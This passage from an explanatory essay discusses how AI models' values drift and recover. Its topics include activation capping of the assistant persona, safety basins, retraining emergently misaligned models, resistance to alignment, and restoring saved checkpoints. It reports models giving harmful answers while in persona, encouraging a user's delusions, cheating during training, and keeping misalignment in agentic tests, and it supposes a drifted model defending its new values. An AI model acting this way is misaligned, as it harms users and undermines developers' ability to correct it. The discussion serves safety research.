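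They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their data, which was close to the normal assistant's average position, so capping presumably nudges many ordinary answers too. They capped eight neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B, then tested both models on 1,100 harmful questions, each with instructions to play a character likely to comply. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on benchmarks for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

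Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and floors and seem to have chosen the best using the same tests, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. Models without capping gave harmful responses to 65% to 89% of such questions, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful responses to roughly a quarter to a third of them. In replayed conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions and led Llama to recognise suicidal remarks as a sign of serious distress.

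In another conversation, the persona recovered without capping. A user had told Qwen to play a broker who dealt in inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several practical questions about ordinary investing, its position returned to the normal range, and in half of the reruns it then refused to help obtain a fake passport. Lu and colleagues interpret the return as evidence of an attractor. They may be right, but the model didn't return on its own, because the practical questions also pushed it towards its professional manner.

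The right floor also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the axis in Qwen 3 32B separately for 31 languages. On a scale where 1 means the same direction as in English, Spanish scored 0.91 and Swahili 0.38. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal average position was below the floor set for English, so capping there would alter its behaviour even when nothing was wrong. The shift would be largest in languages with little text online, where safety behaviour is already less reliable.

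### Safety basins in the space of parameters

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng and colleagues randomly changed the parameters of aligned models. The models stayed safe within a certain distance of their original settings, but safety dropped sharply beyond it. The researchers called the safe region a safety basin and found it with two measures of harm and two sets of test questions.

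*AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin as the region around a model where random changes of limited size keep the success rate of attacks below a threshold. This definition doesn't imply that a model moved away from the middle of the region will tend to return, so a safety basin is not a basin of attraction.

Random changes are also a weak test. A model with seven billion parameters can move in seven billion independent directions, and a random change typically moves it only about 1/84,000 of the total distance along any one of them. Fine-tuning can concentrate its change in a few directions, so it may reach the edge of the basin after a much shorter move. *AsFT* describes the basin as "narrow" in its full title and presents a method intended to keep fine-tuning inside it.

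*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) partly answers this objection with a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning that depends on how far the parameters move, whatever the direction. The guarantee strengthens in proportion to the basin's width. But it covers the average safety of randomly perturbed copies of the fine-tuned model, rather than the exact model people will use.

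### Less noise and slower change

Reducing random disturbances can make chance flips far rarer. At a pressure of 0.2, halving the noise from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the auditor's average time to a flip from about 350 units to more than 70 million. In training, some of the noise comes from the random choice of examples for each step, and using four times as many examples per step halves that part of the noise. On a long task, deleting an agent's stray mistakes from its context might help in the same way, since agents tend to copy what their context contains. No one seems to have tested either measure against flips in a model's values.

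Slower change can prevent a flip when an agent would otherwise fall too far behind. Suppose the auditing rules tighten by 3 units. If this takes 6 units of time, the auditor falls too far behind and ends up lenient, but if it takes 10, she keeps up and stays strict. Slowness helps her only because her strict valley still exists and pulls her along. If the valley is disappearing, or if her values follow a random walk, slower change only delays the result, though it gives other people more time to notice.

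### Training a misaligned model back

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%, even though it had nothing to do with code. In broader tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the advice had mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

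Developers can get a similar result without retraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features in the activations of misaligned models and reduced their misalignment almost to normal levels. This doesn't change the parameters, so the correction has to be applied whenever the model runs.

Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, after which it passed the ordinary tests. But when they asked for answers as a Python string, 0.41% were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Those answers came from only two of the eight questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that much more misalignment remained in models that had learned to cheat. Further safety training removed it in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it persisted on some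 tests where the models acted as agents.

Models can also lose good behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that further fine-tuning tends to move aligned models back towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity. They explain it by treating a model as a program that compresses its training data and uses most of its limited capacity on the largest data set. When a small new data set disturbs the model, its fit to each older set worsens in inverse proportion to that set's size. If there were 1,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as much. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the softest stretches furthest.

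In their experiments, performance fell quickly at first and much more slowly once the model was close to its pre-trained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that models given more good examples did better at first but deteriorated faster when bad examples followed.

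This is consistent with the return to good behaviour that Wang and colleagues found if the latest, smallest part of a model's training is the easiest to remove. In GPT-4o, that part was the insecure code, which came after a great deal of training as a helpful assistant, while in the models that Ji and colleagues studied, it was the alignment training.

### Does an easy return rule out hysteresis?

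An easy return doesn't rule out hysteresis, because Wang and colleagues retrained the model only on good examples, which is strong pressure in the opposite direction. The speed of the return does suggest that if the misaligned state was an attractor, it was a weak one. But the figures of 140 and 6,000 don't show that reversing misalignment takes forty times fewer examples than causing it, because fewer than 6,000 might have been enough to cause it.

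Elasticity is slight evidence against hysteresis, since a single attractor would produce a steady pull towards earlier behaviour. The theorem can't add much to this evidence because its assumptions rule out hysteresis. It describes a model trained on all the data sets together, so its result depends on the amount of each kind of data and not on the order in which the model saw them.

The leftover misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' model shows that its history mattered, but that doesn't require two attractors either. The helpful conversations probably contained little that looked like code, so they may have done little to correct the model's behaviour on code-like requests. An experimenter could test this by retraining the same model on secure code and then repeating the request for a Python string. If the remaining misalignment disappeared, the likely cause would be the lack of code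 examples in the helpful conversations.

### Restoring a saved copy

A developer who has kept the model's earlier parameters can reverse a flip without retraining. Loading last month's file restores last month's model exactly, however hard it would be to train the current model back to that state.

Restoring a copy saved before the flip also discards everything useful the model has learned since. The developer has to know which copy to restore. With 1,000 saved copies in order, they can find the first bad one in about ten tests by testing the middle copy and repeatedly halving the range that remains. This works only if the model stayed bad once it had changed and the test can detect the change. A test would probably miss a model that misbehaves only when a question mentions fishing.

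Restoring the model's parameters doesn't undo changes outside the model. If the agent kept notes or has to continue a long record of its own work, the restored model may pick up the drift from them, as several models did from another agent's trading history. If the developer resumes training on the same data, the change will probably happen again. If other people have already downloaded the changed model, the developer can't recall their copies.

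### Binding a later self

People can't restore an earlier self, so they sometimes limit in advance what their later self can do. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and a gambler may ask casinos to refuse him entry. Both foresee a temporary lapse and can expect to be grateful for the restraint afterwards.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a harder case. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He tells her that his ideals are essential to who he is, and asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She may reasonably think that only the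 young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

The nobleman's safeguard works only if his wife's judgement doesn't change along with his. A KL penalty depends on the original model in the same way, but that model is a stored file and, unlike his wife, can't be persuaded. The nobleman's document doesn't preserve his ideals. If he becomes conservative and his wife keeps her promise, he will lose his estate but remain conservative. Limits on what an AI agent may do without approval would likewise protect people by keeping changed values from having their full effect.

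### Whatever prevents bad change can prevent good change

If the young nobleman had been a fanatic who left the estates to a militia, and had become kinder with age, the same document and promise would hold a better man to the cruel choice he made when young. A safeguard that depends only on the distance from an earlier state doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. The KL penalty blocked harmless algebra as effectively as misalignment. Mixing in good examples is more selective, but somebody has to decide which examples are good, and people in most past centuries would have included some that now seem terrible.

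The researcher Nora Ammann addresses this problem in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts from 2023, by distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate value change according to how the change comes about. Roughly, a change is more legitimate the more the person takes part in it and remains able to question it and turn back, and less legitimate if it bypasses or weakens that ability. Callard's student who works at appreciating music is changing legitimately. It would be illegitimate if a news feed slowly made someone hate his neighbours by showing him whatever keeps him watching. Ammann warns that AI systems could do harm by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by preventing legitimate ones.

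Her distinction is useful for adults, but it applies only to someone who can already take part in changing their own values. A small child doesn't help to decide that hitting is wrong, and a language model has no say in the training that first gives it values. One could reply that such early changes are legitimate if they leave the child more able to question them later, which separates a good upbringing from indoctrination. For AI, this would mean training models that can question their own values and perhaps revise them. Developers have good reason to hesitate, because a model whose values had drifted could use that freedom to defend its new values.

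Values can change through a fair process and still end up bad. Someone can reflect freely for years, listen to every objection and still end up endorsing cruelty. If an AI system did the same, its developers would surely want to restore an earlier copy, even though the process had been fair.
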